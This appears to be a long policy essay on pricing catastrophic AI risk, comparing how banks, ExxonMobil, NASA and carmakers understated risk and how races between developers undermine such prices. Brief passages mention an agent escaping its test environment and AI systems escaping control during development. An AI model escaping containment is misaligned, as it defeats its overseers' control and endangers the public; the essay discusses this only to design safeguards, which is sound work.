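A team can reduce its charge by lowering the estimated probability or death toll, changing the baseline comparison, claiming more risk reduction from its safeguards, or splitting one decision into many small ones. In the earlier example, an epidemic that kills ten million people is priced at $142 million per micro-unit. A careful analyst estimates that a new model would add ten micro-units without safeguards and that the safeguards remove half of them, so the charge is $710 million. The team then adjusts four of the inputs.

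| Input | Careful estimate | Team's estimate | Charge after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added without safeguards | 10 micro-units | 7.5 micro-units | $533 million |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 10 million | 7.5 million | $399 million |
| Share of the risk that rivals would cause anyway | 0% | 25% | $300 million |
| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | 50% | 62.5% | $225 million |

No single change looks outrageous, but together they cut the charge by 68 percent.

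Splitting a decision into parts can understate the risk they create together. Suppose an attack has two steps and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of completing each, or 1 percent overall. A new model raises the chance for the first step to 50 percent, and a new laboratory planning tool does the same for the second. Either product alone raises the overall chance to 5 percent, but together they raise it to 25 percent. If the company compares each product with a world that has neither, it charges for two increases of 4 percentage points when the real increase is 24. It should compare the second product with a world that already has the first.

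An exemption for small updates creates a similar loophole. If the company doesn't charge for updates that add less than 0.1 micro-units, a team can split an update that adds 0.9 into ten smaller ones and pay nothing. The company can prevent this by adding up each team's exempt updates over the year.

### What banks did with their own risk models

Bank regulation provides the best evidence on how far organisations will bias an estimate that determines their costs. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Riskier assets require more capital, which banks find expensive, and large banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate the risk.

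For trading, those models estimate "value at risk" (VaR). A bank's 99 percent VaR is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules that applied in the 2000s, a bank had to hold capital of about three times its VaR, measured over ten days. A bank with a true VaR of $100 million therefore needed about $300 million in capital, but only about $180 million if it reported a VaR of $60 million.

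Regulators checked these reports by counting the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. If there were more than four such breaches in a year, the multiplier rose above three, reaching its maximum of four at ten breaches. In the example, a multiplier of four would raise the capital requirement to $240 million, still less than the bank would have needed with an accurate report. The bank would also face closer supervision, but only after it had benefited from a lower requirement when it was shortest of capital.

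Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks took advantage of this delay. Their data covered 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. Accurate models would have produced 0.63 breaches a quarter, and the actual average was 0.54. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

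Greater risk-taking by banks short of capital can't by itself explain the result, because a bank that reports its risk accurately should still lose more than its VaR on only one day in 100. The banks might simply have had poor models that failed during the financial crisis, when they also lost capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the limit of four breaches a year. Banks just below the limit had more to lose from another breach, because they could still avoid the extra scrutiny. Banks just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below. Banks with more past breaches may also have had somewhat worse models, but there is no obvious reason why model quality would change so sharply at exactly that point.

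The link between low capital and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate reports. An AI developer could likewise expect its estimates to be least reliable in the weeks before a rival releases a better model.

Loans offer an even cleaner comparison, because two banks often lend to the same company. In 2007, Germany began letting banks use their own models to set capital for loans, and 45 large banks chose to do so. Supervisors had to approve each model, so the banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, only some of a bank's default estimates affected how much capital it needed.

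*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default in the same year. Estimates that determined a bank's capital requirement were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. Using actual default rates instead would have raised the capital required for the loans with the lower estimates by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

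The problem was worst for loans made after the reform. The banks do not seem to have rewritten old estimates, since these did not change significantly when existing loans moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and stress that they are not describing outright fraud. Loan officers, for example, may become less keen to record a bad impression of a borrower's management. A tester at an AI company could likewise leave a worrying but inconclusive result out of a report.

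The gap was also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs, such as how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. This is a reason for a developer to let a product team supply as few inputs as possible.

### How JPMorgan's reported risk halved

In January 2012, a group of traders in JPMorgan's London office was exceeding its VaR limit. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new model, built within the same unit, that cut the unit's reported VaR by about half, from $132 million to $66 million. This put the traders back within their limit, and they kept adding to their positions. The "London Whale" trades, named after one trader's nickname, lost the bank about $6.2 billion, according to Begley and colleagues.

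JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look half as volatile as they were. In May the bank went back to its old model and almost doubled the VaR it had announced for the first quarter.

The formula was apparently a genuine mistake. Because it lowered the reported risk, the traders had no reason to look for the error, as they would have if it had doubled the reported risk. The bank's reviewers were also under pressure to approve the model quickly. An internal price could produce the same bias without any dishonesty, because teams would check high charges more carefully than low ones.

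### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

A company can also leave its estimates unchanged but apply a lower price than people think. The state of New York accused ExxonMobil of this in 2018. Ostrager (2019), the judge in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, writes that the company had used two different carbon costs for at least a decade.

ExxonMobil published a "proxy cost" of carbon, which rose to about $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040 for developed countries. It represented every policy that might reduce demand for oil and gas, from carbon taxes to fuel standards. The company used it to forecast demand, and the forecast influenced the oil and gas prices it assumed when assessing new projects.

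The "greenhouse gas cost" was an expense that planners entered for a particular project, covering only the charges they expected the project to pay, so it was generally lower. An unpublished guide gave default figures to about 150 business units, and planners could replace them with local ones. In Alberta, where the law taxed only part of a project's emissions, planners used the existing local rules.

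Of these two costs, only the project cost makes a barrel from Canada's oil sands, which takes more energy to extract, look worse than a cleaner one. Lower demand for oil reduces the value of every barrel, however the company produces it, so the published figure gave ExxonMobil little reason to choose cleaner projects.

New York State alleged that Exxon's planners in Canada had assumed a cost of $24 per ton of emissions for decades into the future, according to *Trial Concludes for Exxon in New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (Kerschner and Mulry, 2019). At that price, a project emitting a million tons in 2040 would pay at most $24 million, compared with $80 million at the published price of $80 a ton. The state claimed that using the lower price had understated the costs of 14 oil sands projects by more than $25 billion. *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* (Peltz,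 2019) summarises the charge as keeping two sets of books.

The state dropped two fraud claims at the end of the trial, and the judge, Ostrager, rejected the other two. For those, the state had to show a misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that ExxonMobil had meant to deceive anyone. Ostrager found that the company had presented the costs as separate measures and had told investors that projects would include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". It had never published the amounts it used for projects.

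Ostrager also doubted that investors cared. No investor testified to having been misled, and the share price did not rise when ExxonMobil published the two reports at the centre of the case. An expert for the state put the higher cost into 27 of the company's financial models but did not show that it would have made any project unprofitable.

The court decided a question of securities law, not whether ExxonMobil's project costs were high enough. One ExxonMobil report described the proxy cost as an estimate of what government policies could cost its investment opportunities, so a reader could easily have thought that the company charged it to projects. ExxonMobil also mentioned the $80 figure when CDP asked whether it had an internal carbon price. That survey answer looks much like one from a company that charges every project $80.

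An AI developer that publishes a price should say which decisions it applies to and when a team may use a different one. Otherwise it could truthfully announce $4.8 billion per micro-unit and use that figure only to decide how much to donate to safety research, while charging its own releases a hundredth as much. Kerschner and Mulry advise companies to align their published climate figures with the ones they use internally. That is good advice for risk prices too, although a company with sound reasons for using two figures can do so if it explains both.

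### NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle

People also underestimate risk when nobody charges them for it. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one.

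At one meeting Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers all answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that nobody could quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed for a number.

*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and about 22 percent, almost 900 times as high, by the engineers'. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights when the programme ended in 2011.

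Feynman suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated poorly with the engineers. An AI developer eager to release a model has a similar motive to underestimate the risk, whether or not it uses a price. A price strengthens that motive for the team that pays it, but it also produces a written estimate that others can challenge.

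### Why outcomes cannot check the estimate

Regulators can catch a bank that underestimates its trading risk because it takes the same kind of risk about 250 days a year. Its losses should exceed an accurate VaR on two or three of those days. If the bank reports only 60 percent of the true figure and its daily losses follow a normal distribution, they should exceed the reported figure on about 20.

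Even that check is easy to weaken. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and commissions. If a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $12 million on its investments but earns $3 million in fees that day, it records a loss of $9 million and no breach.

A company's safety record can't be used to check its risk estimate for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Even 1,000 safe releases would provide very little evidence about the risk of each one, so a company that reported a tenth of its true risk would almost certainly have the same spotless record as an honest one. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

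The threat of a later penalty also fails to stop people from understating risk. Banks short of capital underreported their risk even though regulators might catch them within a year. A product manager who understates a risk of extinction has even less to fear, because they will never face a penalty based on the outcome.

### Checking the estimators instead

Because a developer has no outcomes to compare with its risk estimates, it has to check the people and methods behind them. It can move the estimators out of the product line, so that their pay and promotion don't depend on the release. This helps only if their estimates reach decision-makers unaltered. At NASA, the engineers already had a realistic figure, but the managers used another one.

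Independent reviewers can also share the company's interests. Many employees of AI developers own shares, and an outside evaluator may want to be hired again. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, conclude that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits banks' discretion over how they report risk. They also point out that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. A developer's safety staff may similarly weigh safety against competitiveness when a rival is ahead.

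The study of German loans suggests a way to measure the bias without waiting for a catastrophe. A company could ask two groups to estimate the same inputs for each release, and let only one group's estimates affect the charge. If that group's figures were consistently 25 percent lower than the other's, the company would know roughly how much to raise them. The comparison would not reveal errors that both groups made, such as overlooking the same danger.

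The higher interest rates on those loans suggest another check, comparing the risk estimate with other decisions that depend on it. A team that asks for an expensive security upgrade because its model would be very dangerous if stolen can't consistently claim in its risk assessment that theft would do little harm.

Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate lets outsiders look for mistakes and compare companies' figures. A similar comparison may have helped in Germany, where Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for the few firms that also had an outside credit rating. A developer can't safely publish every detail of how someone might build a biological weapon, but it can publish its assumptions about the number of attackers, the death toll and what its competitors will do. Together, these assumptions can change a charge severalfold, and outsiders can challenge them without secret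 knowledge.

Simpler rules leave less room for favourable assumptions. Behn and colleagues see advantages in measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, however risky the assets are. An AI developer could similarly set a standard charge for each level of capability and let a team's own analysis reduce it by no more than a quarter. A team facing a standard charge of $800 million could then reduce it to no less than $600 million, however optimistic its analysis.

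However, a team with very good safeguards would also pay $600 million. Earlier bank rules had this problem because they put loans of very different quality in the same category, which gave banks a reason to choose the riskier ones that paid more interest. A minimum charge protects well against manipulated estimates, but if it makes up most of the bill, teams lose much of their reason to buy safeguards.

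### Scoring forecasts of smaller events

A company can score its estimators' forecasts of events that might lead to a catastrophe, even though nobody can score a forecast of extinction. It might ask them how likely outside testers are to break a safeguard within a month, or how many beginners will complete a laboratory task with the model's help.

The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an estimator believes that testers have a 60 percent chance of breaking a safeguard. Forecasting 60 percent gives an expected score of

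0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Forecasting 10 percent to please the product team gives an expected score of 0.49. The estimator therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring works only if the estimator cares more about the score than about the charge. If a low forecast saves a team $100 million, the team will accept a bad score, which is another reason to keep estimation separate from the product line.

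Estimators who forecast small events well won't necessarily forecast a catastrophe well. An estimator may predict very accurately whether testers will break a filter and still have no idea how many people would try to start an epidemic. Scores on small events can be used to identify careless or biased estimators, but not to confirm that the final number is right.

Near misses can help too, if people treat them as warnings. Before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight it burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the gas to burn the seals at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

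If a company charges teams for near misses, the teams may stop reporting them. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. A developer could likewise waive the penalty for a team that reports an agent escaping its test environment, and still raise its estimate of the risk. The team would then pay more for later releases, but it should pay much more than that if someone else discovers an incident it hid.

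### Charging for what nobody has tested

If a high risk estimate costs a team money, the team has a reason not to run tests that might produce one. The company can counter this by charging a high default until the team provides evidence for a lower charge. Suppose the company assumes that any model past a capability threshold adds 20 micro-units of the epidemic risk described earlier. The default charge is then $2.84 billion. A team that can show its model adds only five micro-units would save $2.13 billion, which could fund a lot of testing.

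A team with a lot at stake might repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The company should require teams to register each test before they run it and to report every result.

Charging for a value near the top of the range of uncertainty has a similar weakness, because a team can lower its charge by claiming more confidence than it has. Independent estimators should set the range, and the company can check their past forecasts to see whether their ranges are wide enough. If results fall outside an estimator's 90 percent ranges four times in ten, the ranges are much too narrow, and the company should widen them before it calculates the charge.

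## Why companies and agencies drop or override their own prices

Independent estimators and minimum charges protect a price only as long as the company keeps using it, and managers can overrule or abolish it. Carmakers that put a value on deaths faced furious juries, and at least one later discouraged its staff from writing about danger at all. American agencies have changed or dropped the value they assign to a death after a change of government. Competition gives AI developers another reason to override a price, since their rivals may not have one.

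### The $200,000 death

In the early 1970s Ford calculated whether it was worth modifying American cars and light trucks so that less fuel would leak and burn in certain crashes. The change would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million vehicles, and Ford expected it to prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. Ford valued each death at $200,000, most of which was lost earnings. Including the burns and damaged vehicles, the benefits came to about $49.5 million, which was less than the cost. The benefits would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued each death at more than about $690,000.

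The calculation became notorious because of the Ford Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. After a Pinto crash killed one person and badly burned another, the jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

Ford's calculation probably mattered less in court than people remember. The law professor Gary Schwartz found that Ford wrote it for the federal road safety regulator, that it concerned cars rolling over, and that the judge did not let the plaintiffs use it to argue for punitive damages. But the jury heard other evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of a safer fuel tank against the danger.

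In 1973 a General Motors engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote a similar analysis that also valued a death in a fuel fire at $200,000. He multiplied this by up to 500 deaths a year and divided by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which gave about $2.40 a car. GM did not move its fuel tanks. In a later case, *Moseley v. General Motors*, the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, including a final $1 million added for emphasis. Jurors said the analysis proved GM had known about the risk.

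In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* attributes the award partly to GM's own study of fire risks and design-change costs. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Chrysler faced a $250 million punitive award after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for new tooling and 50 cents a vehicle.

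The companies usually ended up owing much less than the juries awarded. The judge in the Pinto case cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, the judge in the Malibu case cut them to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out those against Chrysler. Since 2003, the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the original Malibu award was about 45 times the compensation.

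The economist Viscusi counted more than 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Ten involved cars, and he thinks a company's risk analysis triggered most of those ten. His list can't show how often a risk analysis leads to such an award, because it leaves out companies that wrote an analysis but won their case or were never sued. An experiment can test the effect more directly.

### What mock jurors did with a higher value of life

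Viscusi surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service about hypothetical cases. They punished companies more for risky decisions when the companies had done a risk analysis, even a sound one of the kind regulators use.

He then tested whether a company could protect itself by valuing lives as highly as the government does. He gave almost 700 people cases in which companies had used different values. Many still wanted punitive damages when the company had used the government's figure, the value of a statistical life (VSL). They also chose awards above whatever figure the company had used, to send it a message. For example, a juror might award $2 million if the company valued a life at $1 million, but would need about $10 million to send the same message if the company used $7 million.

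A company that valued lives more highly therefore faced a larger penalty, even though it would have bought more safety. This result is perverse for anyone who wants companies to use a high price. The size of the effect in real trials is less certain, because real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, and judges can reduce awards. The direction is believable, since people asked to choose an unfamiliar sum of money often start from a number they have just heard.

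### GM's ignition switch

In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn the engine off while the car was moving. The company had considered a recall in 2007 and assumed it would cost about $100 million, but there is no evidence that anyone estimated how many lives it would save.

A rough estimate would have been enough. At $5.8 million per death, the value the Transportation Department adopted soon afterwards, the recall had to prevent only about 17 deaths to be worth its cost. GM eventually linked 124 deaths to the switch. Some of those people had died before 2007, and GM could not have known the final number, but it didn't try to estimate it, even roughly.

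GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. His report described a list of words that GM had told employees not to use in writing, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "apocalyptic", "death trap" and "You're toast". The report also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done about a problem but nobody intended to do it. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at their neighbours to indicate that someone else was responsible.

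In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argues that GM neglected safety because courts were hostile to companies' risk analyses. The banned words support this explanation, because companies mainly ban words from documents they expect opposing lawyers to read out in court. The nod and the salute support it less, because people also avoid responsibility in many large organisations that juries have never punished. Valukas did not explain how the culture arose.

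GM saved little by not reporting the defect. The regulator fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, for this failure, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

### Protecting honest analysis

Viscusi wants companies to value lives at least as highly as the government does, and he wants the law to give them a safe harbour, or legal protection, when they do. Under his proposal, if a safety measure cost more than its benefits, calculated using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the company would not be negligent for leaving it out, and plaintiffs could not show the jury the analysis. If the measure passed this test and the company still left it out, the analysis would not be protected.

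The proposal would protect careful companies without excusing the best-known careless ones. Ford's calculation, for example, would not have qualified. At the $3 million value of a statistical life that Viscusi used in 1982, preventing the 180 deaths alone was worth $540 million, about four times the cost of the change. Even after adjusting for inflation between the early 1970s and 1982, the benefit would have easily exceeded the cost.

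One objection is that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong test for a company that endangers other people. The law professor Gregory Keating has argued that those who expose others to a risk of death or serious injury owe them more precaution than such a test requires. British law has a similar rule, which requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safe harbour could meet this objection by protecting a company that declined a safety measure only if the measure would have cost several times its benefit.

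Manipulated estimates are a bigger problem. The company itself estimates how many people will die, and the charge on German banks' loans shows how inaccurate such estimates can become when money depends on them. A company could understate the deaths so that a safety measure appears not to be worth its cost, then keep the analysis from the jury. A judge or an independent expert would have to check the analysis before it was protected. An expert could check the estimate for a car part against crash records, but two honest experts could disagree by a factor of 100 about an AI model that might help somebody start an epidemic. It would then be very hard to say whether the analysis deserved protection.

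### A written catastrophe price in court

No court would hear a case about human extinction, so an AI developer faces lawsuits only after a catastrophe that most people survive. In the earlier release example, the company bought a $50 million safeguard against an epidemic that would kill 10 million people but rejected a $1.2 billion delay that would have removed the remaining risk.

Suppose the epidemic then happens. The company's files show that it knew the disaster had a one-in-five-million chance, put a value on avoiding it, and chose not to wait because waiting was too expensive. To jurors looking at millions of deaths, the low probability would mean little. If they behaved like Viscusi's mock jurors, using the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million a life would not protect the company and might raise the award.

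But the leading developers already write that their models could cause catastrophes, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. A plaintiff could use such a report to show that the company knew about the danger, whether or not the company had set a price. The price would add evidence of how much the company was willing to pay to reduce the danger. This evidence is damaging if the price is as low as Ford's, but the company can also use it to explain why it bought the $50 million safeguard.

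A developer would be making a mistake if it followed legal advice to keep the price out of writing, because people can't check or apply an unwritten price, and staff would soon learn to avoid the subject, as they did at GM. The better precautions are to set the price no lower than the government's, apply a disproportion factor, and record every safeguard the company bought or rejected because of the price.

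### The EPA stops pricing deaths from air pollution

Governments face less risk from juries than companies do, but their prices depend on politics. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an economic analysis of new emission standards for gas turbines. The analysis estimated the cost to industry but put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. For decades these benefits, mostly prevented deaths, had been the largest in federal regulation.

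The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason for no longer putting a money value on cleaner air. It argued that its earlier single-figure estimates had led the public to think it understood that value better than it did. It said it would keep estimating the tonnes of pollution avoided, but would not return to money values until it was confident enough in the modelling.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had never relied on single figures alone. Its software calculates a range for both the number of deaths and their value, and its analysts repeat the calculation with different assumptions. On the National Academies' recommendation, the agency also asked experts how strongly fine particles affect death rates, and used their answers in dozens of analyses. The VSL also rests on a large literature,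 and a 2025 OECD review covered 277 studies from 49 countries.

They also point out that the EPA did not treat costs the same way. Costs are uncertain because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than expected. The turbine analysis discusses this uncertainty in six lines and concludes that its cost estimates may be too high, but still reports them in dollars.

The EPA also questioned whether reducing particles below the national air quality standard brings any benefit, and whether an analysis should count a fall in particles when the rule targets a different pollutant. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the standard is a policy choice and that the evidence shows harm below it. They also argue that a prevented death is a benefit whichever pollutant the rule targets. When the United States imposed a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit in 1974 to save fuel, for example, it also reduced road deaths.

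Bryan Hubbell once led the EPA group that produced these analyses, so he is partly defending his own work. His rebuttal is still convincing, because leaving a benefit out of a comparison has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and nobody at the EPA claims zero is the best estimate.

The agency's own figures for an earlier rule show how little the uncertainty can matter. In 2024 it tightened the standard for fine particles, which it expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. It put the net benefit at up to $46 billion, or as much as $77 for every dollar of cost, which implies a cost of about $600 million. At those upper figures, the benefits could have been overestimated 70 times over and still exceeded the cost. An analysis that left out the benefits would have shown only the $600 million cost.

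The EPA has changed how it counts benefits with each recent administration. During President Trump's first term, it left the benefits of reducing particle pollution out of its main comparison of costs and benefits for a rule on mercury. Under President Biden it put such benefits back, and in 2026 it removed them again, going further than before. The latest change removes the main public argument for strict rules, though it does not automatically weaken any rule, since the law often prevents the agency from basing a decision on costs and benefits.

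An AI developer's new chief executive could use the same argument to drop a price on catastrophic risk, and it would sound even more convincing because the risk estimates are far more uncertain than those for air pollution. But the revenue forecast for an unreleased model is uncertain too, and an executive would still include it in the business case. A developer could protect the price by requiring anyone who rejects an estimate to supply another, with reasons, and by charging the default amount until they do.

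### The higher value for children

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, made a more defensible change the same winter. In April 2024 it had told its analysts to include a calculation that valued the life of anyone under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

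The commission gave several reasons in its Federal Register notice (2026). Other agencies use one value for everybody. The doubling was based on four survey studies, some of them with parents in Milan and Orlando, and none concerned product injuries. The value of preventing a death also fell by half on a person's eighteenth birthday, which makes little sense. Economists who support pricing lives, including a co-author of the research behind the guidance, had raised these objections before it took effect.

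The commission also worried that a new and disputed multiplier would give companies another reason to sue. In 2023 a federal appeals court had thrown out its rule on window blinds, partly because of arithmetic mistakes in the cost-benefit analysis. The commission added that the doubling made it look as if the agency was inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

Politics also played a part. The commission had considered itself independent of the White House's guidelines on such values, but after a presidential order in February 2025 it accepted that it had to follow them. Its decision is still quite different from the EPA's, because the commission continues to put a price on every death and replaced a weakly supported figure with a better supported one. It also published its reasons so outsiders can judge them, and a company that changes its price on catastrophic risk should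 do the same.

### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Competition can defeat a price even when everyone at the company believes in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. Suppose that whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, *V*, and pays a cost, *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't, each player loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

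Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player subtracts one payoff from the other. Only *πV* − *I* remains, so leading is better whenever the prize *V* is larger than *I* ÷ *π*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion. These numbers are invented.

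| Reason to deploy | Smallest prize that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | $11 billion |
| The leader expects to gain overall | $122 billion |
| The two players together expect to gain | $233 billion |

If the prize is $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each would rather lead than follow. The paper calls the range of prizes between $11 billion and $122 billion the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

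An internal price has the same problem because it applies only to added risk. If a rival will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system, going first adds no risk, so the charge is zero however high the price.

The result depends heavily on that certainty. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys its system if the company waits, and suppose that waiting is worth nothing if the rival waits too. The company should then go ahead only if

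*πV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*

With a prize of $50 billion, the left side is $35 billion. If the company counts a loss of $1 trillion, it should wait unless it is at least 65 percent sure that the rival would deploy anyway. If its price also includes harm to the public, raising the loss to $10 trillion, it should wait unless it is at least 96.5 percent sure. A high price therefore has a strong effect as long as there is some doubt about whether the rival would deploy, and executives under pressure to release will be tempted to overstate their certainty.

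The model also assumes that the race is already under way. The paper cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the earlier stage, when both players can still choose to cooperate. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

### When a higher price makes a company hurry

A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to go first. Suppose it estimates that its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, that its rival's has an 80 percent chance, and that an unsafe system would cause $1 trillion in losses. The expected loss is then $100 billion if the company goes first and $200 billion if the rival does. By its own estimates, the company prevents $100 billion in expected losses by going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this amount the "saviour premium".

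Raising the price makes the premium larger. If the company counts losses of $10 trillion, the premium is $1 trillion, and the company would deploy even a commercially worthless system to beat its rival. The calculation is correct if the company is safer and the rival will deploy. But both companies may believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument when it counts the benefits of staying at the frontier in its favour. A developer that uses a price should therefore not let its own staff decide how much safer it is than its competitors. An outside evaluator who has tested each company's safeguards could decide that. Without such evidence, the developer should assume there is no difference.

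### What a price costs one company in the race

A developer also chooses how much to spend on safety, and here the loss from a catastrophe does not cancel out. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer that makes a disaster less likely protects its chance of winning the prize, *q*, and avoids its own loss, *d*. A small increase in the probability of avoiding a disaster is worth *q* + *d* times the increase. If the prize is worth 1, the developer has an even chance of winning, and its own loss would be 0.1, that multiplier is 0.6. If an internal price raises *d* to 5 by counting other people's losses, the multiplier rises to 5.5, about nine times as much.

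Adopting a price lowers a developer's chance of winning. In the model, that chance equals the developer's share of all developers' total performance. Suppose companies A and B each have a performance of 100, so each has a 50 percent chance. A then adopts a price and moves computing power from performance to safety. Its performance falls to 80, which lowers its chance of winning to 80 ÷ 180, or about 44 percent. If winning is worth $100 billion, A's expected winnings fall by about $5.6 billion.

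Whether total risk falls depends on how B reacts and on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider one case in which each developer can independently cause a disaster and another in which only the winner can. The figures below are again invented.

| | A's chance of winning | Risk from A's system | Risk from B's system | Total risk if either can cause a disaster | Total risk if only the winner can |
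|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a price | 50% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| A has a price, B doesn't react | 44% | 4% | 10% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| A has a price, B cuts corners | 44% | 4% | 16% | 19.4% | 10.7% |

A's price lowers total risk unless B becomes much more reckless. The break-even point for B's risk is about 15.6 percent if either company can cause a disaster and 14.8 percent if only the winner can.

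B might even become safer. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies for developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In many cases, total safety was higher when the less worried developer received the subsidy, because a comfortable lead let it spend less on performance and more on safety. If A slows down, B gets a similar advantage without a subsidy. But the study did not test what happens when only one developer adopts a price. In other cases, total safety was higher when the more worried developer received the subsidy, so A can't rely on B becoming safer.

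A unilateral price can raise total risk if the company adopting it, A, was already safer than its rival, B, and the price reduces A's chance of winning too much. Suppose A's system has a 4 percent risk, B's has a 10 percent risk, and each company is equally likely to win. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the total risk is 7 percent. A new price cuts A's risk to 3 percent but halves its performance, so its chance of winning falls to a third. The total rises to 7.7 percent because the more dangerous company now usually wins. If either company could cause a disaster, whether or not it won, the total would instead fall from 13.6 to 12.7 percent.

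The assumption that either company can cause a disaster is more realistic when the danger is an AI system escaping control during development, since a system can escape from a company that is losing the race. So a single company has good reason to adopt a price even if its rivals don't, particularly for safeguards that reduce performance only slightly. Long delays are harder for one company to justify alone, because it would fall far behind and a rival may release in the meantime.

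### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers already face this conflict without a formal price. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

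Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models told Axios that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

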